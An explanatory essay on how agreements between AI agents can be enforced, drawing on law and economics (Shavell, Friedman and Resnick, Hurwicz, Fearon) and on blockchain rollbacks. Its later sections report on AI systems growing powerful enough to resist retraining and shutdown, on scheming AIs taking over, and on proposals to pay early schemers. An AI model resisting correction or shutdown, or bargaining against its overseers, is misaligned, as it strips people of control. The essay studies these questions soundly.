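Suppose agent A has 10 in an escrow account and owns nothing else that the enforcer can reach. A can't lose more than 10, even if its contract with B sets a fine of 2,000. A gains 2 by defecting on a cooperating partner. If the enforcer proves a share p of breaches, A expects to lose at most 10p, so no fine deters A unless the enforcer proves more than one breach in five. If it proves only one in ten, A gains 2 and expects to lose at most 1.

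If the reward for lone defection rises from 5 to 9, A gains 6 by defecting, and the enforcer must prove more than three in five breaches to deter it. If the reward is above 13, even certain proof won't deter A. A's balance of 10 may also back several deals at once. At the original reward of 5, A gains 10 by defecting on five deals together, so the balance can secure at most four, even if the enforcer proves every breach. If A can withdraw the money before the enforcer rules, it has nothing at stake.

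### Parties that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages that a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens liability. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. People and firms with few assets may therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant, although an accident could cost billions.

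In Shavell's model, an injurer can take care at a cost of x, which lowers the probability a(x) of an accident that costs its victims L. The best level of care for society minimises x + a(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y smaller than L minimises x + a(x)y instead, so it takes less care.

Suppose B handles customer records for A, and a leak would cost A 100. Careful handling takes effort worth 3 to B and lowers the chance of a leak from 10% to 5%. This saves 5 on average, so the effort is worthwhile. But if B must pay for any leak and has only 40, it can lose at most 40. Care then saves B only 5% of 40, or 2, which is less than the effort. B has a reason to be careful only if its assets exceed 60.

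Liability can induce care from parties with fewer assets if it applies only to careless parties, which lawyers call a negligence rule. B then pays nothing for a leak if it was careful, and otherwise expects to lose 10% of its assets of 40, or 4. Care costs only 3, so B takes care, and it would do so with any assets above 30. Shavell proves that, in general, a negligence rule can secure proper care from some parties whose assets are too small for strict liability to do so. But the enforcer must verify how careful B was, and an agent's effort is often hidden.

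An injurer may also escape payment because nobody finds it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and propose separating the two problems. A record of who is behind an AI agent makes the responsible party easier to find, but it doesn't help if that party can't pay. A deposit solves both problems, up to the amount deposited, because the enforcer already holds the money.

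### What deposits and insurance cost

Deposits are hardest on small participants. To deter skimping, a deposit must exceed 2/p, where p is the share of breaches the enforcer proves. If that share is half, each deal needs a deposit just above 4, and an agent with capital of 100 can run 24 deals at once. If it is one in ten, each deal needs just above 20, and the same agent can run only four, while a firm with capital of 100,000 could still run thousands. Weak evidence therefore gives large participants an advantage, even over small ones that are just as honest.

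Shavell raises a similar objection to rules that exclude anyone below a minimum level of assets from a risky activity. A chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses might be only $100,000 because accidents are rare. Anyone willing to pay about $100,000 for the right to operate the plant should be allowed to, but a requirement to own $2 million would exclude some of them. Shavell (2005) again warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets.

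Insurance ties up less money, because the premium depends on the average loss rather than the largest one. In the example of the customer records, full cover for a careful B would cost about 5, although a leak costs 100. But a platform would have to require insurance, because B wouldn't buy it voluntarily. B has only 40 to lose, so without insurance it expects to lose at most 4. Shavell shows that injurers who are indifferent to risk and can't pay for all the harm they might cause never choose to buy liability insurance.

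Insurance compensates A whether or not the insurer can check how B handles the records, but it gives B a reason to be careful only if the insurer can check. In that case, the insurer can charge 5 for careful handling and 10 for careless handling, so B saves 5 by making an effort worth 3. If the insurer can't check, B pays the same premium either way. An uninsured B with assets of 70 would have taken care, so compulsory insurance can make leaks more likely.

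### Cheap new names

A reputation can deter an agent that has little money, as long as the agent can't abandon that reputation. Suppose A skimps on a deal, gains 2 and returns under a new name. If the new name costs less than 2 and partners treat newcomers as well as anyone else, A profits each time it does this, so a bad record doesn't deter it.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem in a market where players meet at random and a public record shows what each name has done. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can defect on anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone after a single defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation across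 the market.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". In the running example, a newcomer might have to cooperate in its first deal while its established partner defects. The newcomer earns 0 instead of 3, and this loss of 3 outweighs the 2 it could gain by cheating and starting again. But the deal yields a total of 5 instead of 6, and honest newcomers lose as much as returning cheats. If both sides defected instead, the total would fall to 2, and the newcomer would lose only 2, just enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

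Friedman and Resnick describe milder dues for newcomers on the auction site eBay. Sellers might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proves that in a large market where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that requires dues from newcomers. The dues lose some of the gains from full cooperation, and the loss grows with turnover. With the paper's payoffs, it is about 5% of those gains if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 14% if a quarter do.

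Charging a fee for each new name deters cheaters without disrupting any deals, and unlike a deposit, it doesn't require anyone to judge conduct. But a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundredth as much to the rich, so deterring them takes a fee a hundred times as high.

Friedman and Resnick therefore propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary certifies only one name per person in each marketplace, and encryption can keep even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Players distrust any uncertified name. People keep their privacy but can't escape a bad record by changing names, so newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment before others will cooperate with them.

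### Agents created for a single task

This scheme assumes that one person can't easily become two. A principal, however, can start a new copy of an AI agent for every task and shut it down afterwards. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a running copy with its own history and tools. An instance that exists for only one deal has no later business to lose and can't be fined after the deal. Dues don't help either, because the instance won't exist long enough to benefit from the trust it has earned.

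The lasting identity therefore has to belong to the principal. Suppose a principal expects to send out 50 more agents, each of which will earn 3 if its partners trust it and 1 if they don't. Skimping on one deal gains 2. It puts 100 in future earnings at risk if the record follows the principal, but nothing if the record ends with each agent instance.

Existing login systems do only part of this. Chan and colleagues point out that an access token usually works with a single service, so it can't link an agent's conduct across partners, and that it can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. They suggest agent IDs that could do both. Fake identities already cause large losses. One person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating many accounts to stream them.

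But permanent records also create risks. Chan and colleagues warn that thieves could steal IDs, that attackers could use leaked activity logs to choose which agents to target, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

A principal can also be short-lived or poor. Shavell noted in 1986 that US states typically set no minimum capital for forming a company. If an agent's principal is a company with no money, the enforcer can identify the company but can't collect anything from it. Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

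### Promises outside the contract

The fine of 2.5 is enough to deter A only if the enforcer knows everything A stands to gain by defecting. Suppose a competitor of B offers A 1 to skimp. A would then earn 2.5 under the contract after the fine, plus 1 from the competitor, for a total of 3.5. That is more than the 3 it would earn honestly. The fine would have to exceed 3 to deter A, but an escrow service that doesn't know about the offer has no reason to set it that high.

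Promises between A and B can also cause trouble. The fine has the same effect as a pair of promises in which each agent pays the other 2.5 for cooperating. The payments cancel if both cooperate, and a lone defector pays its victim 2.5. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie find that in many games players would not choose such promises for themselves, even if promises are public, binding and free to make.

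Suppose B has promised to pay A 2.5 if A cooperates. Instead of promising the same in return, A can promise to hand back any such payment and to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates. The resulting payoffs are below, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1.9, 4.1 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by defecting, whatever B does. B can foresee this and cooperates, because it then earns 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. A earns 3.9 instead of 3, while their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.

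B could do the same to A. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, in a two-player game, neither player will accept less than it could get as the only one making promises. For A and B, this is almost 4 each, and they can't both get that much out of a total of 6. So no equilibrium in which they make definite promises leads to mutual cooperation.

A can do this only because each agent chooses its promises alone. If a joint contract with the fine of 2.5 already binds both agents, B earns at least 2.5 by cooperating, and no promise from A can lower that. A then can't get more than 3 by adding promises, and it already earns 3 by cooperating. A joint contract is therefore safer than separate promises, as long as neither agent can cancel it alone.

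In other games, promises can upset an outcome that was already stable and efficient. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only the first driver swerves, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2, which is the highest total. If only the second swerves, they earn 2 and 0. If neither swerves, each loses 10.

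The first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. This makes swerving so expensive for the first driver that it will certainly go straight, which forces the second to swerve. The first driver earns 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay the 20.

Geffner and colleagues solve this by having the players add to their promises in small, capped steps, continuing after each step only if everyone agrees. In one of their examples, a joint plan would give the first player 10 and the second −3, while doing nothing gives both 0. The first player promises the second 1 more in each of six rounds, until the plan gives the first player 4 and the second 3. If either player deviates, they stop adding promises and drop the plan, and no single promise is large enough to change that.

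They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the highest possible total that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. Other, less efficient equilibria may remain. The cap also has to apply to every promise the players can make to each other, so a platform that controls only its own payments couldn't guarantee the result.

The outcome also depends on which contracts the agents can offer. According to *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013), the economists Ellingsen and Paltseva found that efficient equilibria always exist in a more general contracting game, where players can propose punishments as well as rewards.

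### Harm to outsiders

A contract protects only the parties to it. Suppose a joint project raises A and B's total payoff from 2 to 6 but pollutes a river, which lowers the payoff of people downstream by 5. Society loses 1 overall, and the fine for breaking the agreement makes this loss more likely.

In principle, the people downstream could pay A and B slightly more than 4 to drop the project, and everyone would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that private bargains of this kind can deal with such harms. But if 5,000 people each lose 0.001, few of them will take the trouble to organise a payment.

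Some contracts work because they harm an outsider. Jackson and Wilkie cite research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, who showed that a seller and its customer may sign an inefficient contract to keep a competitor out of the market. AI agents that stick to a price-fixing agreement also cooperate at their customers' expense.

Making an agent more loyal to its principal doesn't protect outsiders either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs an online shop and serves its owner well by charging some customers unfairly high prices or buying goods that damage the environment.

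Outsiders therefore depend on public law. Shavell considers several policies, each with a weakness. Safety regulation can require precautions even from injurers without assets, but it doesn't make them pay for the harm that remains, so they may still do the activity too often. Victims can insure themselves, as many drivers do against uninsured motorists, or a public fund can compensate them. Either option helps victims but gives injurers no reason to take more care.

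### Who is liable in 2026

AI agents are not legal persons, so courts can order only the people and companies behind them to pay. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, likewise treats an automated system's actions as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties agree otherwise. It also provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because an automated system made it. The model law has force only in countries that enact it.

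Private organisations are also adding standards. The Legal Context Protocol came out on June 24, 2026 (American Arbitration Association, *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). It is meant to make legal terms easy to find and verify, and to connect them to the deals that agents make (American Arbitration Association, *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, podcast episode). The organisations behind it cite forecasts of a large market, including one, reported by The Paypers, that AI agents could handle 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028.

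Even when the terms are clear, winning a case is of little use if the losing principal has no money. The terms also don't bind anyone who never accepted them.

Kolt asks whether legal penalties can influence AI agents. The law controls human agents, such as employees and trustees, partly through their self-interest. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "don't necessarily care about money". A developer could program an agent to value its own money, but the agent would then have a reason to put its own interests ahead of its principal's. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which penalties don't fix.

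A fine can still work through the principal, even if the agent is indifferent to it. A principal that has to pay 2.5 for each breach has a reason to choose an agent that keeps agreements. Shavell's analysis of making one party liable for another's acts suggests that, for this to succeed, the principal must have assets at stake and be able to control what the agent does.

Some rules of agency law, which governs people who act for others, could weaken this incentive. Kolt warns that if a principal's liability depends on how much it controls its agent, a principal could avoid liability by supervising its AI agent less. A rule that fits better makes principals liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt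 doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

Several companies may also share responsibility for one agent, because one develops the model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay. A developer whose safety tests had revealed a fault might then have to pay for a breach that a small user couldn't afford, even though the developer took no part in the deal.

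## Parties too powerful to be sanctioned

A fine also depends on whoever collects it. If A skimps on a deal, the escrow service should pass A's deposit of 2.5 to B, but the people who run the service decide whether to do so. If A pays them 1 to return the deposit instead, A keeps 4 of the 5 it earned by skimping, more than the 3 it would earn honestly. Some parties, such as governments, may have nobody above them who could punish them for breaking an agreement.

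### Why enforcers enforce

The economist Kaushik Basu criticises economic analyses of law that leave out the enforcer. According to an LSE report (2015) on one of his lectures, he argues that a fine requires a third player to charge it, so a two-player game no longer describes the incentives correctly. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, he asks why "ink on paper" should make drivers slow down, or make a traffic warden run after the few who don't.

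Basu argues that a law can change what people expect of each other. In one of his examples, two players must choose the same square out of ten without communicating. If someone publicly names a square, the payoffs stay the same, but each player now expects the other to choose that square and so chooses it too. Similarly, a warden may hand out tickets because they expect their superiors to punish idleness, and the superiors expect the same from those above them. Enforcement is therefore also an equilibrium, and it can collapse without any change in the law if enough people stop expecting it.

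In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes the game that lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. An outcome can be a Nash equilibrium when only legal moves count, but stop being one when someone considers a bribe. A second guard could watch the first, but someone would then have to watch the second, and so on without end.

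Hurwicz describes several ways out of this regress. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corruption. Three guards can watch each other in a circle, although this fails if all three collude. Hurwicz also thinks that some officials, though perhaps rare, refuse bribes on principle and have the power to stop others from taking them. Developers might try to train AI agents to refuse on principle too.

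The customers of an escrow service can act as the voters. Suppose the service expects to earn 100 in future fees, and customers discover one bribe in ten and then leave. Taking a bribe costs the service 10 on average. A gains only 2 by defecting, so it can't offer a large enough bribe. But if the service holds deposits of 2.5 from each of 1,000 agents, it can take all 2,500 and disappear, and the prospect of earning 100 in future fees won't prevent that.

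Groups can also punish cheats without an official enforcer. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) apply a model of collective punishment to medieval merchants. Suppose a seller gains 2 by cheating one of two buyers, and each buyer's next order is worth 1.5 to the seller. A boycott by the cheated buyer alone costs the seller 1.5, too little to deter cheating. A boycott by both costs 3, which is enough, but the other buyer loses by joining and doesn't care what happened to the first.

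In the model, the second buyer joins the boycott anyway. If it refused, everyone would conclude that joint boycotts no longer work, and it would lose its own protection. The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. An institution with no power to punish anyone, such as a court of village elders, can give them a common standard. The standard has to be general and stable, and it must recognise each buyer's own kind of grievance, or that buyer will have little reason to defend the system.

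### Operators that override the ledger

Blockchains reduce the need to trust a single operator, because many computers keep copies of the ledger and check new entries against the same rules. But the people who run those computers can agree to change the record.

They did so on Ethereum in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and an attacker used a flaw in the program to withdraw much of its money. Fortune (2016) reports that no authority could simply return the money, so a group of friendly hackers tried to steal it back, with partial success. Developers then proposed changing the ledger itself. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said that neither it nor any other single entity could make the decision, and turned to the community (Wilcke, *To fork or not to fork*, 2016).

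The change took effect on July 20, 2016, and moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract that repaid the fund's investors. Roughly 85% of the miners, who ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger, adopted it, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016). Some of those who objected kept the old ledger running, where the theft was not reversed. Six days later, *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explained that the foundation was putting its resources into the new ledger but did not oppose the existence of others. Anyone with a contract on Ethereum now had it on two ledgers with different records of who owned what.

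A recent reversal affected many more transactions. On August 30, 2026, an attacker on the Cronos blockchain pushed up the price of a thinly traded token about 100-fold (Daodu (2026), *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). The attacker then used the token as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending program. Cronos's validators, who approve its new entries, halted the network and restored it to the last block before the attack. The network's operators called this a "validator-consensus emergency action" (Cronos Network (2026)).

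The Cronos rollback undid about $111.2 million of the borrowing in the Tectonic exploit, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). It also erased every other transaction from the same 1 hour and 54 minutes. Another $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, where the Cronos validators had no power.

Suppose B had delivered a market analysis to A during those two hours, and an escrow program had paid B for it. After the reversal, A would have both the analysis and the money, and the ledger would have no record of the sale. B would have to rely on A to pay again.

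The Cronos team defended the reversal by pointing out that the attacker would otherwise have kept control of the borrowed assets. White notes in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the reversal was possible partly because Cronos has relatively few validators, many of them controlled by its affiliate Crypto.com. Daodu argues that deliberate reversals are mathematically possible on larger networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, but hard to carry out because thousands of independent operators would have to coordinate. Ethereum's operators did coordinate in 2016, although the network was then only a year old.

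On ledgers that nobody can override, by contrast, stolen money can be hard to recover. After thieves stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in 2026, anyone could follow the stolen tokens across public blockchains in real time, but billions of dollars stayed out of reach. Tether and Circle could freeze some of the tokens they had issued because they had kept central control over them, according to Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026). The provider Unit has since introduced delays on deposits and withdrawals, which give it more time to identify stolen money but also slow down honest users.

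### Profiting from the order of entries

The operator of a commitment device can exploit its users without reversing anything. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the operator has interests of its own. On many blockchains, a block producer sees incoming transactions and decides their order.

Suppose A orders computing time at any price up to 10 while the market price is 8. The block producer can buy the computing time at 8, place this purchase ahead of A's order, and resell to A at 10. Every entry is valid, but A pays 2 more than the market price. An auctioneer can also raise A's price if the winner pays the second-highest bid. If A bids 10 and the next bidder offers 6, a fake bid of 9 raises A's price from 6 to 9.

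Mediators raise a related problem. Some methods for getting AI agents to cooperate require each agent to know how the others work inside. Companies may not want to reveal this to competitors, so they might ask a mediator to check the agents and vouch for them. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent could then bribe the mediator to lie, and the mediator would risk little because no single agent could prove it.

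An operator can prove cryptographically that it ran the promised program. In 2023, producing such a proof added 10 to 20 times the normal running time, even for small neural networks. Monitoring operators and penalising those who cheat takes less computation, but this fails if a single fraud earns far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from an attack of this kind.

### Promises by a party that is growing stronger

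States often have no enforcer above them. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when war destroys resources they could have divided. One of his explanations is that a state whose power is growing can't commit itself to future restraint.

Suppose A and B share an income of 100 in each of eleven periods. Either can start a fight, which costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the income from then on. B would win with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.2 from the next period onwards.

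If B fights now, each side expects half of 1,100, minus 10, which is 540. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period. After that, A can threaten to fight for the remaining 1,000. Fighting would give A 800 minus 10, or 790, so A won't settle for less, and B can get at most 210 of that 1,000.

| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| **B fights now** | 540 | 540 |
| **Peace, with no way to bind A** | at least 790 | at most 310 |
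| **Peace, with a binding equal split** | 550 | 550 |

B therefore fights, although both sides would do better under the equal split. A is willing to promise B the first 100 and then 45 in each of the other ten periods, but B knows that A will gain by breaking this promise once A is stronger.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell emphasises large, rapid shifts of power as a cause of war. In one of his examples, peace between two parties, A and B, is possible if B's chance of winning a war stays at 0.43 or above in later periods, or if it falls to 0.2 but by only 0.05 per period. A can then use each period's income to compensate B for the power B is about to lose.

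### What can bind the strong

Mutual dependence can keep the peace by making a fight more damaging. If A and B needed each other's work so much that a fight would do each of them more than 125 in damage, B could do better by keeping the peace. The greater damage would make fighting less attractive to B now and weaken A's threat later. This works only if the dependence lasts. If A will be able to replace B's work by the second period, A's threat is as strong as it would be without the dependence, and B still fights now.

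A could also transfer something valuable at the start. If A gave B an asset worth 240 to each of them, peace could give each side 550. This fails if A has no such asset, or if A can seize it back once A is stronger. A might prefer to pledge the asset as collateral and recover it after keeping its promise. Then A has to trust the holder to return it, and the holder has to be able to keep it from A if A breaks the promise.

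Exchanging in small steps reduces the gain from cheating. Suppose A and B agree to swap datasets, and each dataset costs its owner 60 to deliver. If A delivers first, B can save 60 by keeping its own data. If cheating would cost B only 7 in lost future business, A has no reason to trust it. But if they swap the data in ten equal parts, B can save at most 6 by withholding a part before A stops delivering, so the loss of 7 is enough to deter it.

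Exchanging goods in small steps doesn't work unless the parties have some further reason to be honest. If B had nothing to lose after the deal, it would withhold its last part. A would foresee this and withhold its own last part. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the exchange would never start. Some goods, such as a password, also can't be split into useful parts. And if each part makes the receiver more powerful, the exchange can create the shift in power that the parties fear.

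Medieval rulers could rob merchants without being punished. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds helped protect merchants by organising boycotts. Suppose a ruler can seize goods worth 20 from one of 100 merchants, and each merchant's future trade is worth 10 to the ruler. The ruler makes a net gain of 10 if only the victim stops trading, but a net loss of 980 if all 100 merchants do.

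Boycotts are hard to sustain because a ruler who has lost most of the trade can offer very good terms to the first merchants who return. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast therefore stress that a guild needed the power to punish members who broke the boycott. Customers of a dishonest ledger operator would also find a boycott hard to sustain, since each might want to leave only if its trading partners left too, and the operator could offer discounts to those who stayed.

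Loans to governments are a modern case, because a foreign court can seldom seize property a government holds in its own country. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1989 that the wish to borrow again may not be enough to make a government repay. At some point, the government can stop repaying, invest the money abroad, and use those savings in bad years. It then no longer needs new loans, so the threat to refuse them has no force. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to governments must rest on more direct sanctions, such as interference with trade.

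Their argument assumes that the government can find foreign institutions that will reliably keep its savings or insure it. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright replied in 2000 that lenders, like governments, may be unable to commit to keeping their promises. A government that has defaulted might then find no safe substitute for its old lenders, which can give it a reason to repay. Other economists have argued that a default also damages trust in a government's other dealings. Likewise, excluding a powerful AI agent from one market would matter only if the agent couldn't get what it needed elsewhere.

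### Advanced AI systems with no law above them

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how several very capable AI systems could make credible promises to each other if none dominated the others and all were too strong for any law to control. It describes serious drawbacks to every method it discusses.

The systems might inspect each other's code, but this may reveal little, because today's AI systems develop their abilities through training and even their designers understand little of what happens inside them. Systems trained by different methods might understand each other less well than people do. A system that looks honest might also have arranged before the inspection for something outside it, such as another program, to break the promise for it.

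The systems could instead build a much more capable arbitrator to judge whether each means what it promises. If several built it together, each could watch for the others trying to bias it, like Hurwicz's circle of guards. The arbitrator would need a lot of resources and would have to grow along with the systems it judged. It might still fail, and the post points out that researchers can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, despite having far larger brains. One commenter doubts this comparison, because researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI system could share its complete weights. Another asks whether such an arbitrator would become the dominant power.

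Trust might also spread through intermediaries. If A can verify B because they share components, and B trusts C because of past dealings, B can vouch for A to C and for C to A. This takes fewer resources than building an arbitrator, but it depends on which links exist.

Simple automatic devices are easier to verify. For example, a system could build a machine that retaliates whenever a sensor detects an attack. But such a device can't represent a complicated trade agreement, and it may respond to a false alarm. Unforeseen weather anomalies have contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons, according to the post.

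A record of honest dealing is less useful when the stakes are rising. A system that plans to cheat once the prize is large enough would still keep its small promises, so keeping them is weak evidence of what it will do later. A system that could eliminate the others would also have few future dealings to protect. In reply, a commenter suggests that the systems could use their early dealings to arrange many small decisions instead of a few large ones. This works only if no single step gives one side a decisive advantage.

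Better commitment methods could also make threats more credible. The post argues that these methods would help cooperation more than threats, because most of them need the other side's participation. A partner in a trade has a reason to help verify a promise, whereas the target of a threat can refuse to look at the evidence. Simple automatic devices, however, suit threats better than trade.

### Promises between people and AI systems

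People can currently hold an AI system to an agreement because they can retrain it or shut it down. If AI systems become powerful enough to resist retraining and shutdown, their promises to share resources or power with people later would have the same weakness as A's promise in the eleven-period example.

Some researchers propose making deals with AI systems before they become too powerful to sanction. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses systems whose goals conflict with their developers' but that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In return for a later reward, such a system could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous systems. A stronger system might demand a substantial share of control over the future, so developers should be able to offer less in an early deal.

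The AI also has reason to doubt that people will keep their side of these deals. Redwood Research notes that the AI would want better terms to make up for the risk that they don't pay. If an AI would work for a guaranteed reward of 10 but sees only a 25% chance that people will pay, they have to offer 40.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a post from 2025, suggests a way to raise that chance. An AI isn't a legal person, so a developer can't sign an enforceable contract with it. The developer would instead sign contracts with several people the AI trusts, preferably in different countries. Each would agree to publicly recommend that AIs work for the developer. The developer would pay them if the AI had worked safely and usefully and wanted to spend the reward in an acceptable way. They would separately promise the AI that they would spend the money as it asked.

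A court could enforce the developer's contracts with these people but not their promises to the AI, so the scheme still depends on their honesty. A commenter on the post expects its credibility to come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, rather than from any legal or cryptographic mechanism.

Another participant objects that an AI can hardly tell whether the contracts exist, because the developer controls what the AI sees and could fake them. An AI that works freely on the internet would be harder to deceive, since a convincing video call takes more effort to fake than an email. But it would also be harder for people to monitor.

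Other critics think the scheme could do harm. They worry that systems skilled at manipulation would get the best deals, that researchers might negotiate on their own, and that making promises credible could also make blackmail credible. One doubts that people could bargain successfully with hostile systems that excel at manipulation. Another points out that current models lack the lasting identity and intentions that a deal over several years seems to require.

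The most basic objection is that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain more by breaking the deal than people could offer it for complying. The reply is that the proposal covers only systems without a decisive advantage, for which a credible reward could make complying the better option. People must still judge correctly which systems those are.

An essay in Lawfare proposes a broader legal change, giving AI systems basic private-law rights, including the right to make contracts. People and AI systems with conflicting goals could then use contracts to pursue their own ends without a damaging conflict. Trade would give both sides something to lose, but this protection could disappear if an AI system no longer needed anything people could sell it.

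The timing of the reward is another difficulty. One commenter on the 2025 proposal argues that people should pay only once they can detect AI systems that do catastrophic things, because a hostile system could misuse an earlier payment. Waiting makes the deal safer for people, but the AI must then do its part first and trust them to pay later, when they may no longer need its help.

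## Cooperation that rests on future dealings

An agreement can hold without an enforcer if each side wants the other's future business. Economists call this a relational contract. Miller and Watson describe it as a plan that everyone accepts and nobody gains by departing from, even though a court couldn't enforce all of it. Watson writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". Enforcers often want future business too. An escrow service, for example, stays honest to keep earning fees.

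### How firms manage without the law

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin, and found that the companies often ignored contract law. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years. Each year, 59.5% to 75% of the sampled orders lacked agreed terms or a binding contract, although the manufacturer couldn't resell packaging printed with a customer's design. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected they could cancel an order by paying the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit.

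Firms kept their promises mainly because they wanted more orders and a good reputation. Some buyers sent "report cards" to their suppliers' top management. Many firms avoided detailed contracts because they expected that a partner who signed one would do only what the contract required. They were more likely to use the law when a default could be very damaging or when the relationship was already over. Car dealers often sued after a manufacturer cancelled their franchise, because they had no future business to protect.

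Macaulay warns that the sample may be biased. These firms also had advantages that AI agents may lack. Buyers could test most of the products, and some salesmen and purchasing agents had known each other for 25 years.

According to Kay's *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract*, the law professor Ian Macneil developed such observations into a theory of relational contracting, first in a 1974 article and then in a book. Economists later asked exactly when future business is valuable enough to keep both sides honest.

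### When the future outweighs the temptation

Suppose A and B play the original prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fine. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Both agents cooperate until one defects, and from then on both defect.

An agent that always cooperates gets 3/(1 − δ). One that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

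3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. The same calculation works for other payoffs:

δ ≥ (payoff from defecting − payoff from cooperating) / (payoff from defecting − payoff after a breakdown).

The weight δ depends on patience and the chance of dealing again. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending after each round and the agents discount later money at 5% per round, δ is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86. If the chance of ending is 50%, δ is about 0.48 and cooperation fails. For an agent created for a single task, δ depends on the principal's future rather than the agent's.

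A known last round is a problem for cooperation because nothing that happens in it can affect later dealings. In one session of an experiment in *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001), eight fixed pairs of students played nine rounds. One student in each pair decided whether to enter a deal, and the other then decided whether to carry it out. All eight pairs completed the deal in round eight, but nobody entered one in round nine.

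Jonathan Levin's 2003 work made relational contracts simpler to analyse. Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) explain in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* that if the parties' situation stays the same and they can pay each other, they can do as well as possible by behaving the same way in every period, because they can reward or punish each other with money straight away instead of changing how they work together later.

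### What the agents must do unaided

With no enforcer, the agents have to monitor and punish each other. One advantage they have over an escrow service is that they can act without proof. Agent A can stop buying agent B's sloppy market analyses even if it can't prove to a third party that they are sloppy.

A still has to notice the sloppiness and remember it. Suppose A detects a defection with probability p. B gains 2 by defecting, and loses 2 in every later round if A detects it. The required δ is then 1/(1 + p). It is 1/2 if A notices every defection, 2/3 if A notices half of them, and about 0.91 if A notices one in ten. If A starts each deal with no memory of the last, defecting doesn't reduce B's later payoffs.

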